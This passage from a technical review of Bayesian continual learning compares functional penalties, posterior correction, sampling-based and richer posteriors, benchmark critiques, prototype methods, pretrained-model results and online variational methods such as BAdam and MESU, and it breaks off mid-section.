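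After each task, FROMP makes a diagonal Laplace approximation of the posterior over weights. It then converts the uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the outputs. For a regression network, if $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs at the stored inputs with respect to every weight, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights, the covariance of the outputs is approximately $K=J\Sigma J^{\top}$. While training on the next task, FROMP minimises

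$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{s}\bigl(m_s(\theta)-m_s^{\text{old}}\bigr)^{\top}K_s^{-1}\bigl(m_s(\theta)-m_s^{\text{old}}\bigr),$$

where $m_s$ lists the predictions at the stored inputs from task $s$, and $\tau$ is an adjustable strength. Consider the network $w_1w_2x$ with one stored input, $x=1$, and a variance of 0.01 for each weight. Then $K=0.02$. With $\tau=1$, moving to $(4,1/4)$ costs nothing and moving to $(1.5,1.5)$ costs $1.25^2/(2\times0.02)\approx39$, so the penalty now puts the two moves in the right order.

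FROMP stores the inputs where the loss has the highest curvature with respect to the model's output. For a two-class classifier, this curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so the method keeps examples near the decision boundary. Pan and colleagues found that careful selection helped most when the store was very small.

Pan and colleagues derive FROMP from the variational objective, but simplify it in several steps to reduce computation. They replace the penalty on the weights with an approximate functional one, treat tasks as independent, ignore changes in the output covariance during training, and optimise a single setting of the weights. They also tune $\tau$. Each training step needs derivatives at all the stored inputs, so the extra computation grows with the number of tasks.

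### Sequential function-space variational inference

Rudner and colleagues keep more of the variational objective in their method, called S-FSVI. They train a mean and a variance for every weight, and approximate the network by a straight line around the means, which turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over outputs. In the simplified version they use in practice, the penalty for one output at one input is

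$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{k_{\text{old}}}{k_{\text{new}}}+\frac{k_{\text{new}}}{k_{\text{old}}}-1+\frac{(f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}})^2}{k_{\text{old}}}\right],$$

where $f$ is the output at the mean weights and $k$ is its variance. This is VCL's formula for a single weight, with an output in place of the weight. Rudner and colleagues prove that FROMP's objective is nearly the same but lacks the terms that keep the new variance close to the old one. FROMP takes its variances from a Laplace approximation after training, while S-FSVI learns them during training.

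The divergence comes from the variational form of Bayes' rule, but the linear approximation, the treatment of different inputs and outputs as independent, and the choice of comparison inputs are separate decisions. The choice of comparison inputs can strongly affect accuracy. Rudner and colleagues compare the networks at a mixture of stored inputs and inputs from the current task. On Split-MNIST, removing the stored inputs reduced accuracy from 93% to 20% when all ten digits shared one output layer, but made no difference when each task had its own.

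A functional penalty therefore protects the old function only around the inputs where it compares the networks. Rudner and colleagues acknowledge that their method includes a form of replay. They found that no rule for choosing the stored examples was consistently better, so they chose them at random. Researchers are still looking for better inputs at which to compare the networks. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) names FROMP as the method closest to its own, but its method selects inputs by their position inside a learned boundary around consolidated knowledge.

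### Correcting the old posterior

Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, gives a formula for what all these penalties leave out. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on old example $i$. A Gaussian $q_t$ fitted to the old data in effect replaces each $\ell_i$ with a quadratic substitute $\hat\ell_i$, whose slope and curvature are averages over $q_t$. VCL uses only these substitutes. Variational training on the old and new data together would instead minimise

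$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_{\text{new}}]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_t)+\sum_i\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\ell_i-\hat\ell_i\bigr],$$

where the sum also includes a term for the original prior. Khan calls the sum the correction.

For the loss $\theta^4$, the VCL row of the table gives an average curvature of 3, so the substitute is $1.5\theta^2$. At $\theta=0.5$, the substitute is 0.375 and the true loss is 0.0625. At $\theta=2$, the substitute is 6 and the true loss is 16. VCL therefore resists small changes to this weight too strongly and large changes too weakly. The correction adds back the difference between the true loss and the substitute, but calculating it requires the old loss.

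Khan derives the main families of methods from this formula. Without the correction it gives VCL, and with a further approximation it gives EWC. For a linear model with squared error and a Gaussian of fixed width, the correction for example $i$ is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\hat y_i(\theta)-\hat y_i(\theta_t)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction and $\theta_t$ the old weights. This is a penalty on changed predictions, like those in the functional methods. A neural network needs a further term, which multiplies the old model's error on the example by the network's departure from a straight line. Matching the old predictions is not enough there, because some of those predictions were wrong. Replaying old examples is a cheap way to approximate the missing part.

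A more flexible posterior makes the correction smaller. With squared error, a linear model and a full covariance matrix, the correction is zero, which agrees with the proofs for linear regression. A full covariance matrix is too large to store for a big network, so the practical options are to summarise the old data better or to keep some of it. Calculating the whole correction would require every old example, as joint training does. Even then, a mean-field learner would reach only the best mean-field fit to all the data, which leaves out the correlations between weights.

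## Experiments on whether better posteriors reduce forgetting

If Bayesian penalties fail mainly because they approximate the old posterior crudely, a better approximation should reduce forgetting. Ritter and colleagues found that keeping the correlations between weights within each layer raised accuracy, which fits this prediction, but they still used a single Gaussian. Kessler and colleagues tested the idea more directly by drawing samples from the posterior of a very small network.

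### Sampling the posterior

Their test has five tasks, and in each the network must separate circles from squares in a plane. The tasks lie side by side, so the correct boundary extends further to the right with each one. All tasks share the same outputs, which makes the test domain-incremental. The network has two layers with 10 hidden units and fewer than 200 weights.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its path for a fixed number of small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. Given enough time, the samples come from the true posterior, whatever its shape. Researchers consider HMC the gold standard for Bayesian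 neural networks, but it is too slow for most of these networks.

A list of samples cannot serve directly as the next prior, because HMC needs a density and a gradient at every weight setting. Kessler and colleagues therefore fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians that can have several peaks:

1. Run 20 HMC chains on the first task, each with 10,000 steps after a warm-up of 1,000.
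2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the samples, using held-out samples to choose the number of Gaussians.
3. Run HMC on the second task's data alone, with the mixture as the prior.
4. Repeat for the remaining tasks.

With the data from all five tasks together, HMC reached a test accuracy of 100%. Across 10 random seeds, the sequential version of HMC forgot earlier tasks and did little better than VCL with a single head. VCL with a separate head for each task clearly beat sequential HMC, despite having a much cruder posterior. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the separate heads, rather than the posterior that the learner passed on, preserved performance on the old tasks. They saw similar results on a second set of toy tasks.

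Exact updating would have matched joint training and reached 100% here too, so these results don't refute it. The sequential version became inexact when it replaced the samples with a mixture. According to Kessler and colleagues, the mixture removed probability from regions of weight space that the next task needed.

They had checked that networks drawn from the mixture classified the current task as well as the original samples did. That check can't detect the problem, because the weight settings missing from the mixture matter only for later tasks. Suppose the settings that solve both the first and second tasks hold one millionth of the posterior probability after the first task. Exact updating can still recover them. If each new example is twice as probable under those settings as under the others, 20 examples outweigh the million-to-one odds, since $2^{20}$ is about a million.

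But even 200,000 independent samples would miss those settings about 82% of the time, leaving no samples there to fit a Gaussian to. If the nearest Gaussian is centred 10 standard deviations away, its density at those settings is $e^{-50}$ times its peak, and it would take more than 70 such examples to compensate. Knoblauch and colleagues' memory theorem describes this kind of loss, in which a learner drops solutions that a later task requires.

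Kessler and colleagues also tried normalizing flows, which turn a simple distribution into a complicated one through a series of invertible functions. One type was very sensitive to the random seed and made the sampler numerically unstable. The researchers now argue against sequential inference over network weights altogether. The experiment shows that good samples are not enough if the learner cannot store the distribution they came from. A better way of storing it might work on a network this small, but the problem gets harder as the number of weights grows.

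### Richer posteriors and compounding errors

In *Can Expressive Posterior Approximations Improve Variational Continual Learning?* (2020), Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues used a normalizing flow in each layer of their network to generate one random multiplier per input unit. The multiplier scales the means of all the weights leaving that unit, so those weights vary together, which a mean-field Gaussian does not allow.

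They compared this posterior with a mean-field one on ten permuted MNIST tasks, using three hidden layers of 200 units, no stored examples and three random seeds. The table shows percentage accuracy on the tasks seen so far, averaged over the whole sequence.

| Passes through each task's data | Mean-field | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.9 | 73.9 |
| 50 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
| 100 | 64.5 | 67.7 |

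The richer posterior did worse with short training and slightly better with longer training, but a gain of one to three points across three seeds is weak evidence of an improvement. Training for 100 passes instead of 50 reduced accuracy by more than 13 points with either posterior, so training length mattered far more than the choice of posterior.

The method also passes on only part of the richer posterior, because its penalty compares the old and new Gaussians for particular values of the multipliers, not the two complete distributions. Like the HMC experiment, this one therefore tests a richer posterior together with an imperfect way of passing it on.

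Another possibility is that each approximation is tolerable but the errors accumulate. Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, tried to limit this by using several old posteriors in the penalty. With two of them, the learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(D_t\mid\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\log p(D_{t-1}\mid\theta)\right]-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{t-1})-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{t-2}).$$

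The older posterior $q_{t-2}$ contains nothing about task $t-1$, so the learner has to train on that task's data again, at half weight. If every posterior were exact, this objective would have the same solution as ordinary VCL. With approximate posteriors, a bad estimate affects only half of the penalty. A variant gives more weight to recent posteriors.

On a version of permuted MNIST with limited memory for old examples, average accuracy after ten tasks was as follows:

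| Method | Replays old data | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | 40 |
| Replay without a penalty | Yes | 51 |
| VCL | No | 78 |
| VCL with a coreset | Yes | 81 |
| Temporal-difference VCL | Yes | 89 |

The new method also replays old data, so the improvement from 78% to 89% doesn't by itself show whether errors compound. But replay without a penalty reached only 51%, so replay alone cannot explain the improvement, and the Bayesian penalty contributed more than the stored examples in this test.

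On the same authors' version of Split-MNIST, the penalty made much less difference. After five tasks, accuracy was 57% for the unprotected network, 59% for replay, 64% for VCL and 62% for VCL with a coreset. VCL's accuracy varied by 11 points either way (two standard deviations over ten seeds), which is too much to tell the methods apart.

### Benchmarks that favour penalties

The choice of benchmark matters so much that Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that common tests made penalties look better than they were. They group EWC, VCL, synaptic intelligence and similar methods as "prior-focused", because each treats the old model as a prior. They propose five conditions for a realistic test:

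- New inputs resemble old ones closely enough to cause confident mistakes.
- All tasks share an output layer.
- The network does not know the task at test time.
- The learner cannot freely retrain on old tasks.
- There are more than two tasks.

Permuted MNIST fails the first condition. Shuffling the pixels makes each task's images look unlike any the network has seen, so the network starts each new task uncertain. In most applications, new situations look confusingly like old ones, so the network makes confident mistakes at first. Farquhar and Gal compare the shuffling to randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover whenever it reaches new terrain.

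Testing with separate heads also hides confusion between classes from different tasks. A network that has learned the digits 0 to 7 in pairs may mistake a 1 for a 7, which it saw more recently, but it cannot make this mistake if the experimenter restricts the answer to 0 or 1.

Farquhar and Gal ran VCL on single-head Split-MNIST with and without a coreset of 40 images per task. They also ran a version that kept the coreset but reset the prior to its original form before every task, which removes the Bayesian penalty for forgetting and leaves the rest of the method in place. VCL without a coreset completely forgot the old tasks, and so did EWC. The coreset appeared to account for all of VCL's advantage. A method that replays images from a generative model was almost perfect, though no version of it was fast.

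In another experiment, they trained the single-head networks in the usual way but ignored every output at test time except the two for the correct task. All the methods did well, so the networks with only a penalty could still tell 0 from 1 but could no longer rule out the other digits. Because the training was identical, this is strong evidence that knowing the task at test time can make a penalty look much more effective than it is.

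Separate heads are still reasonable when the task is known. For example, a hospital may always know which scanner produced an image. Farquhar and Gal accept that some applications do not need all five conditions, but ask researchers to state which ones they drop.

### Stored examples and class prototypes

By 2023 some Bayesian methods did well even in the class-incremental setting. Kessler and colleagues compared several of them on Split-MNIST and Split Fashion-MNIST, which replaces the digits with ten kinds of clothing. Methods with a coreset stored 200 examples per task. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over 10 seeds, with standard errors.

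| Method | Coreset | Split-MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | No | 33.0 ± 0.1 | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| VCL with a coreset | Yes | 53.0 ± 18.6 | 61.1 ± 17.0 |
| HIBNN | No | 85.5 ± 3.2 | 43.7 ± 20.2 |
| FROMP | Yes | 84.4 ± 0.0 | 68.5 ± 0.0 |
| S-FSVI | Yes | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 80.6 ± 0.4 |
| ProtoCL | Yes | 93.7 ± 1.1 | 82.7 ± 1.7 |

FROMP and S-FSVI are the functional methods from the previous section, which penalise changes in predictions. In van de Ven and colleagues' Split-MNIST experiment, plain replay with the same amount of memory (100 stored images per digit) reached 88.8% accuracy. The networks and training differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Bayesian part of S-FSVI adds a few points at most to what the stored images provide. Rudner and colleagues' own test supports this, since S-FSVI's accuracy fell to 20% without stored inputs.

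Stored examples alone are not enough, though. VCL had the same number and averaged only 53%, with large differences between runs. It uses them only just before testing, whereas ordinary replay uses them while learning each new task.

HIBNN is the exception in the table because it scores well on Split-MNIST without stored examples. It has separate heads and identifies the task by using the Bayesian uncertainty of its predictions to choose among them, but this was unreliable on the clothing images.

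Kessler and colleagues' own method, Prototypical Bayesian Continual Learning (ProtoCL), applies Bayes' rule to far fewer numbers. An ordinary neural network, the encoder, turns each image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The method assumes that the embeddings of each class scatter around a central point, the class prototype, and keeps a Gaussian posterior over the position of each prototype. It updates each coordinate with the same rule as in the earlier example with task means of −1 and +1.

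Kessler and colleagues set the noise variance to 0.05, so each example adds 20 to a prototype's precision. A prototype that starts at 0 with a precision of 20 moves to $2000/2020\approx0.99$ after 100 examples with an average embedding of 1. The method also counts how often each class occurs. It classifies a new image by comparing its embedding with every prototype and picking the most probable class.

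Unlike the learner in the earlier example, ProtoCL keeps one mean per class, and the training label determines which one to update. Learning about the digit 7 therefore doesn't change the posterior for the digit 1, as long as the encoder stays the same.

But ProtoCL trains its encoder by ordinary gradient descent, with no distribution over the weights, so the embeddings of old images move as it learns new classes. ProtoCL uses a coreset of stored examples to keep the old prototypes in the right places. The exact Bayesian part of the method thus prevents interference between prototypes, while the stored examples protect the encoder, which contains almost all the weights.

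*Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (2024) trains a network in advance to turn examples into exact updates of a small Gaussian model. During continual learning, the network processes examples without gradient descent, so its weights stay fixed and nothing stored in them is lost.

On photographs, all these methods did much worse. The next table gives Kessler and colleagues' class-incremental results.

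| Method | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | Training time on CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROMP | 48.9 ± 10.9 | – | 1,425 |
| S-FSVI | 50.9 ± 3.9 | 20.0 ± 2.4 | 44,434 |
| ProtoCL | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 24.0 ± 1.3 | 384 |

ProtoCL's lead over S-FSVI is within about one and a half standard errors on both datasets, so its accuracy is competitive but not clearly higher. Its advantage in training time is much clearer, as it trained more than a hundred times faster on CIFAR-10. Applying Bayes' rule to a few prototypes was therefore at least as effective here as approximating a posterior over the whole network, and much faster.

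### Recent comparisons with pretrained models

All the networks in these experiments learned from scratch. Most applications now start from a large pretrained model, and penalties have become useful again there for learners that are not allowed to store old data. In direct comparisons, replay still prevents far more forgetting than penalties do.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, applied EWC to an image model pretrained on a large labelled dataset. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a correction to each one, formed by multiplying two much smaller matrices. After each task, they added the corrections to the frozen weights and updated a running total of the Fisher information. They applied the next task's penalty to the whole correction because the effect of either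 small matrix depends on the other.

All their image tests were class-incremental, with no stored examples. Besides CIFAR-100, they used DomainNet (345 classes in six visual styles), ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) and ImageNet-A (photographs that standard classifiers often get wrong). The table gives final accuracy in per cent, and "best rival" means the best of seven other methods designed for pretrained models.

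| Dataset | LoRA without a penalty | LoRA with EWC | Best rival | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 92.8 |
| DomainNet | 69.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 40.0 | 59.9 | 57.6 | 65.0 |

The penalty closes about half the gap to joint training on the first three datasets and four fifths of it on ImageNet-A. In van de Ven and colleagues' experiments, EWC reached only 8.2% on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100. The pretrained model reaches 83.0% without any penalty, so most of the improvement since then comes from pretraining, but the penalty's contribution is no longer negligible.

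The penalty reduces forgetting but also makes the model learn new tasks less well. On ImageNet-R, the model retained 96% of its peak accuracy on earlier tasks with the penalty, compared with 79% without it. However, its accuracy just after learning each task was 93% of that of a model trained on that task alone, compared with nearly 100% without the penalty. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the Fisher estimate becomes less accurate as tasks accumulate.

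One of their experiments tested how the quality of the approximation affects accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 86.4% when they measured the Fisher information for the two small matrices separately, and 87.9% when they measured it for the whole correction. The better measure of importance therefore helped, but by less than adding a penalty did. They did not compare the penalty with replaying old images.

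*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) does make that comparison, for models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Researchers from the University of Texas at Austin, KAIST and Microsoft taught two such models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, sequences of ten simulated tasks. They measured the average fall in a task's success rate after the model learned later tasks. The table gives these falls in percentage points, and a negative number means that the success rate on old tasks rose.

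| Model and set of tasks | No protection | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, LIBERO-Object | 70 | 61 | −1 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Object | 75 | 77 | 0 |
| Pi0, LIBERO-10 | 56 | 54 | −7 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 76 | 73 | 8 |

EWC hardly helped, while replay prevented nearly all the forgetting. A badly chosen penalty strength could explain part of the gap. For Pi0 on LIBERO-Object, the penalty did not reduce success on new tasks, so a stronger one might have prevented more forgetting. For GR00T on the same tasks, the penalty reduced success on new tasks from 96% to 83% without reducing forgetting, which suggests that a stronger one would not have been enough.

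Replay used about 20% of each old task's data in this comparison. With only 2%, the pretrained models' success rates fell by 10 to 20 points, while those of smaller models trained from scratch fell by 40 to 50. Pretraining therefore makes replay more effective, but the pretrained models still forget a great deal without any old data, so the "resistance to forgetting" in the paper's title depends on having some.

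The penalty may have worked better in the image study because there was less forgetting to prevent. Even without a penalty, Zheng and colleagues' model retained 79% to 88% of its peak accuracy on earlier tasks. A quadratic penalty is most accurate for small changes to the weights, so it should work best when new tasks require little change. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

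The clearest recent evidence that a better posterior can help comes from a much simpler model. In *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) freeze a pretrained image network and train only a final classification layer on its outputs. After each task, they look for a small set of artificial inputs to that layer that reproduces the curvature of the loss on all the data so far. During the next task, they penalise changes in the classifier's predictions on those inputs. The inputs therefore act as a compressed curvature matrix, including the correlations that a diagonal penalty discards.

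On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes split into ten tasks, the method reached 60% accuracy using a memory equal to 0.3% of the data, or about four vectors per class. Replaying the same number of stored examples reached 30%. With a 2% memory, the method reached 74%, close to the 77.6% of joint training. The same kind of penalty did much worse with randomly chosen examples than with the optimised inputs, so the improvement comes from describing the curvature better and not just from combining a penalty with memory.

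This supports the original hypothesis, but only for a model with a frozen encoder, where the curvature predicts the old loss well. Jung and colleagues say that their algorithm does not yet extend to a network's other layers. They acknowledge that, for full networks, weight penalties often do worse than replay.

A penalty and replay can also work together, as Khan's correction formula suggests, and the penalty should help most when the replay memory is small. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports this pattern for networks that learn to estimate the parameters of scientific models. In a sequence of 15 tasks based on air traffic data, adding EWC to replay improved the estimates when memory was limited.

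## Experiments on long data streams that keep changing

Most of the experiments so far had ten tasks or fewer, with clear boundaries between them. A deployed system may face hundreds of changes, many of them gradual, and may not be told when they happen. On such a stream, a Bayesian penalty can protect old knowledge so strongly that the network can no longer learn. Researchers call this failure, the opposite of forgetting, catastrophic remembering.

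### How accumulated evidence makes a network rigid

With a Gaussian posterior, each batch of data adds its curvature to a weight's precision. If a weight starts with a precision of 1 and every batch adds 0.5, the precision after 100 batches is 51 and the standard deviation is 0.14. After 10,000 batches, the precision is 5,001 and the standard deviation is 0.014.

Suppose also that all the data so far favoured the value 0, and that the environment then changes and every new batch favours 1. The posterior mean is an average weighted by precision, so moving it halfway to 1 takes about as many new batches as the learner has already seen, which is about 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

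This is the right behaviour if a single setting of the weights generated all the data. But the precision rises even when no single setting fits, as in the earlier example with two means, and the learner becomes slower to change.

Repeated training on the same data has a similar effect. In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) point out that it makes a model overconfident, because each update counts the data as new evidence. After 1,000 passes, the standard deviation is about 32 times too small. This double counting violates Bayes' rule, but any method that updates its posterior after every batch will do it unless corrected.

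### Updating after every batch

EWC and VCL need a signal when a task ends, because they compute a new penalty at that point. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2018) removes this requirement with Bayesian gradient descent, which treats every batch as a new dataset and uses the posterior from the previous batch as the prior.

Each weight has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The method draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian, sets the weight to $\mu+\varepsilon\sigma$, and computes the gradient $g$ of the loss there. After averaging over several draws, it makes the changes

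$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\eta\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g],\qquad \sigma\leftarrow\sigma\left(\sqrt{1+a^2}-a\right),\qquad a=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[g\,\varepsilon],$$

where $\eta$ is an adjustable learning rate. The variance multiplies the gradient, so the mean of an uncertain weight moves quickly and that of a certain one slowly.

For small $\sigma$, the average of $g\varepsilon$ is close to $H\sigma$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss. If $\sigma=0.1$ and $H=20$, then $a=0.1$ and the new standard deviation is 0.0905. Exact updating would raise the precision from 100 to 120, giving a standard deviation of 0.0913, so the approximation is close in this case. A curvature of −20 would instead raise the standard deviation, which the formula always keeps positive, to 0.1105.

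In 2021, Zeno and colleagues published a successor to Bayesian gradient descent called Fixed-point Operator for Online Variational Bayes (FOO-VB). Its diagonal version also treats weights as independent. Another version keeps some of the correlations between weights, but it must decompose four matrices per layer, which is too slow when the model updates after every image. According to Bonnet and colleagues, this version forgets old tasks less than the diagonal one but suffers more from catastrophic remembering, the opposite failure.

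Neither method discards evidence, so after $t$ batches of similar data, a weight with curvature $H$ has a variance of about $1/(Ht)$, and the updates to its mean shrink in proportion.

*Bayesian Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty* (Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of how shrinking variances affect learning. The researchers compared Bayesian gradient descent with an early version of their own method, which stops the variances from shrinking to zero. They trained networks on 100 permuted MNIST tasks, with 20 passes through each and no signal when the task changed. After ten tasks, Bayesian gradient descent had forgotten slightly less. After 100 tasks, its accuracy on the latest ten had dropped by around 6%, while the other method still learned almost as well as at the start. There were only three runs, but the average standard deviation of the weights fell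 throughout training with Bayesian gradient descent and stayed roughly constant with the other method, as the theory predicts.

### BAdam and the speed of learning

On short streams, Bayesian gradient descent can have the opposite problem. *Towards Robust Continual Learning With Bayesian Adaptive Moment Regularization* (Foster and Brintrup, 2023) argues that it converges so slowly that the weights' standard deviations stay large for much of training. The weights can then still change freely, so the network forgets.

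Their method, BAdam, borrows from the optimiser Adam. It keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of the squared gradient, and changes the mean by

$$\Delta\mu=-\eta\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+10^{-8}}.$$

The rule for $\sigma$ stays the same. Foster and Brintrup expect that faster convergence will move the weights sooner into regions of positive curvature, where a smaller $\sigma$ protects what the network has learned.

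They tested the method without stored examples on class-incremental Split-MNIST and Split Fashion-MNIST, and on permuted MNIST. They also designed gradual versions of the two split benchmarks. In these, the network sees each image once, receives no task labels, and trains on mixed data for a period between tasks. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over 15 runs for the standard tests and 25 for the gradual ones.

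| Method | Split-MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Gradual Split-MNIST | Gradual Split Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20 | 21 | 65 | 20 | 20 |
| Bayesian gradient descent | 20 | 21 | 76 | 20 | 14 |
| EWC | 20 | 21 | 76 | 20 | 21 |
| Memory aware synapses | 21 | 23 | 85 | 13 | 13 |
| VCL without a coreset | 20 | 20 | 51 | 24 | 23 |
| BAdam | 41 | 31 | 81 | 41 | 25 |

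BAdam doubles the accuracy of the other penalties on Split-MNIST, and its accuracy does not fall when the task boundaries become gradual. This is a real improvement on a test where penalties usually achieve nothing, but the accuracy is still far below the 88.8% of plain replay. On the gradual clothing test, BAdam leads VCL by two points, but the reported spread is seven points for BAdam and four for VCL. Foster and Brintrup report that BAdam is fairly sensitive to the starting value of $\sigma$.

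The improvement may come partly from very slow learning. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ does not follow from Bayes' rule, and it limits each step to roughly $\eta\sigma^2$, however large the gradient. With the Split-MNIST settings, $\eta=0.01$ and an initial $\sigma$ of 0.011, this limit is about 0.0000012. Each task takes about 940 steps, so unless $\sigma$ grows, no weight can move much more than 0.001 per task. Running ordinary Adam with equally small steps would test this explanation, but the comparison does not include such a run.

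BAdam also keeps the variance rule of Bayesian gradient descent, which cannot discard old evidence. Its split benchmarks have only five tasks, too few to show whether the network would become too rigid to learn new tasks on a long stream.

### A posterior with a limited memory

With Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), Bonnet and colleagues change the posterior itself, aiming for the one given only the most recent data. Metaplasticity is the neuroscience term for a change in how readily a synapse changes. MESU's update rules closely resemble a 2021 model by Aitchison and colleagues in which each biological synapse tracks its own uncertainty.

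When a new batch $D_t$ arrives, the oldest batch in the memory window has to leave. Bayes' rule adds a batch by multiplying by its likelihood, so dividing by the likelihood removes one:

$$p(\theta\mid D_{t-N},\dots,D_t)\;\propto\;p(\theta\mid D_{t-N-1},\dots,D_{t-1})\;\frac{p(D_t\mid\theta)}{p(D_{t-N-1}\mid\theta)}.$$

The learner no longer has the oldest batch, so it cannot compute the denominator. Bonnet and colleagues assume that every batch in the window contributes equally, which makes the likelihood of the oldest batch the $N$-th root of the likelihood of the whole window. They describe this as an assumption of equal marginal likelihoods, but the step requires the stronger condition that every batch supports the same weights to the same degree. That condition fails when the data change. They acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice and defend it by pointing to their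 results.

The posterior is a mean-field Gaussian, so each weight can be treated separately. Let the original prior have mean $\mu_p$ and variance $\sigma_p^2$. The data in the window contribute a Gaussian factor with mean $\mu_L$ and precision

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_L^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{t-1}^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}.$$

Write $C_t$ for the loss on the new batch, averaged over weights drawn from the new distribution $q_t$. The quantity to minimise is then

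$$\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1})+C_t-\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_L)^2+\sigma_t^2}{2\sigma_L^2}.$$

The first two terms are the VCL objective. The last term has a minus sign, so it reduces the influence of the old data. The preprint and the published article both omit the factor of one half on $\sigma_t^2$. This omission would double the rate at which $\sigma$ returns to its prior value, but the article's update rules agree with the corrected objective.

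For small changes, setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\Delta\sigma=-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial C}{\partial\sigma}+\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma_p^2-\sigma^2)}{2N\sigma_p^2},\qquad
\Delta\mu=-\sigma^2\frac{\partial C}{\partial\mu}+\frac{\sigma^2\,(\mu_p-\mu)}{N\sigma_p^2}.$$

In each rule, the first term fits the weight to the new batch and the second pulls it back towards the original prior. As $N$ grows without limit, the second terms vanish and the rules become those of diagonal FOO-VB for small updates.

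For a Gaussian, $\partial C/\partial\sigma$ equals $\sigma H$, where $H$ is the average curvature per batch. If the data stay the same for long enough, $\sigma$ stops changing when the two terms of its rule cancel. The variance is then

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{NH+1/\sigma_p^2}.$$

With $N=100$, $H=0.5$ and a prior variance of 1, the weight's variance is $1/51$, or about 0.02. A weight that the data do not use has $H=0$ and returns to a variance of 1, so it can still change to fit new data. With $N=10{,}000$, the variance of the weight with $H=0.5$ falls to 0.0002. As $N$ grows further, the variance approaches zero for any weight that the data use.

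Suppose again that the best value for the weight changes from 0 to 1. With $N=100$ and a prior centred on 0, the mean moves halfway in about 71 batches, however long the stream has lasted.

Old batches fade gradually from MESU's memory window of $N$ steps. MESU removes the same fraction of all old evidence at every step, so each batch's influence is multiplied by $1-1/N$ per step and falls to about 37% after $N$ steps. Online EWC, which Schwarz and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same kind of decay in its penalty but applies its factor $\gamma$ once per task. Most of MESU's ability to keep learning therefore comes from a form of gradual forgetting that already existed. MESU applies it continuously and also lets unused weights return to the prior.

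### Two hundred permuted tasks

The main test of MESU trains a network with only 50 hidden units on 200 permuted MNIST tasks. The network processes each image once, one at a time. The memory window is 300,000 images, the length of five tasks.

After the last task, MESU averaged 91.3% accuracy on the tasks in its window, compared with 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for synaptic intelligence. Each figure comes from five runs. Unlike MESU, online EWC and synaptic intelligence received the task boundaries. An unprotected network and a version of EWC that updates after every image both forgot severely.

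Diagonal FOO-VB clearly showed catastrophic remembering. By the end of the stream, its accuracy on a task it had just learned was only around 70%. MESU's accuracy on its five most recent tasks stayed near 90% throughout the stream.

But FOO-VB had a higher average over all 200 tasks, according to the article's supplement. MESU's advantage therefore depends on recent tasks mattering more than old ones. With its window of five tasks, data from 20 tasks ago have less than 2% of their original weight. That may suit a system that recommends news articles, but what a model learned about a rare hazard last seen 20 tasks ago would have almost no protection from being forgotten.

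The supplement also varies the window size and network width. Narrow networks did best on recent tasks with a window of about five tasks, while wider ones benefited from 20 or more. Some of the rigidity therefore comes from limited capacity, which is unusually small in a 50-unit network. The window size $N$ still has to be chosen, because Bayes' rule does not determine how long old data stay relevant.

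Several details favour MESU in the comparison:

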